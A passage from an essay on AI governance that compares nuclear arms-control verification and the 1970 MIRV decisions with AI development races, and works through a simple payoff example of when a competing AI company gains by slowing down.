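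Mauricio Baker was more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concluded that, with the right preparation, verifying an agreement on AI trained with thousands of specialised chips might be no harder than what nuclear inspectors had already managed. The preparation would include ways for inspectors to learn what a chip has been doing without seeing a company's secrets, and a basic inspection system that governments could extend quickly in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to intrusive on-site inspections in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, eighteen years after SALT opened, so it would be optimistic to expect AI inspections to appear in the middle of a race.

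Better verification might also show whose promises are sincere. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the failed American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and found that such plans can win broad support that turns out to be "tenuous and cynical". The MIRV proposals of April 1970 fit this description. A company that promises to stop if everyone else verifiably stops may be sincere, but it risks nothing by promising this while nobody can verify whether the others have stopped.

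### Danger to the builder

MIRVs endangered the United States because of how the Soviet Union responded, but advanced AI might harm its builder even if no enemy acts. Grace argues that even a selfish competitor may do better by going slowly, and a simple example shows when this is true.

Suppose two companies are racing. Being first is worth 100 to each, being second is worth 60, and a catastrophe is worth nothing to either. If both hurry, each has an even chance of being first, and the chance of catastrophe is 50%. Each can then expect

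$$0.5 \times \frac{100 + 60}{2} = 40$$

Suppose that if one company slows down while the other keeps hurrying, the slower one will certainly finish second, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 30%. Its expected payoff is then $0.7 \times 60 = 42$, slightly better than if both hurried.

If instead the chance of catastrophe is 20% when both hurry and 10% when one slows down, hurrying is worth $0.8 \times 80 = 64$ and slowing down only $0.9 \times 60 = 54$, so the incentive to race returns. It also returns if one company's caution barely reduces the danger, as Anthropic argued when it gave up its promise to pause alone.

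Nixon's advisers could at least estimate how many Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack, and they argued about figures such as 44% and 79%. Nobody can estimate as reliably the chance that a company will lose control of its AI, so two executives who face the same competitors and reason equally well can still disagree about whether to slow down.
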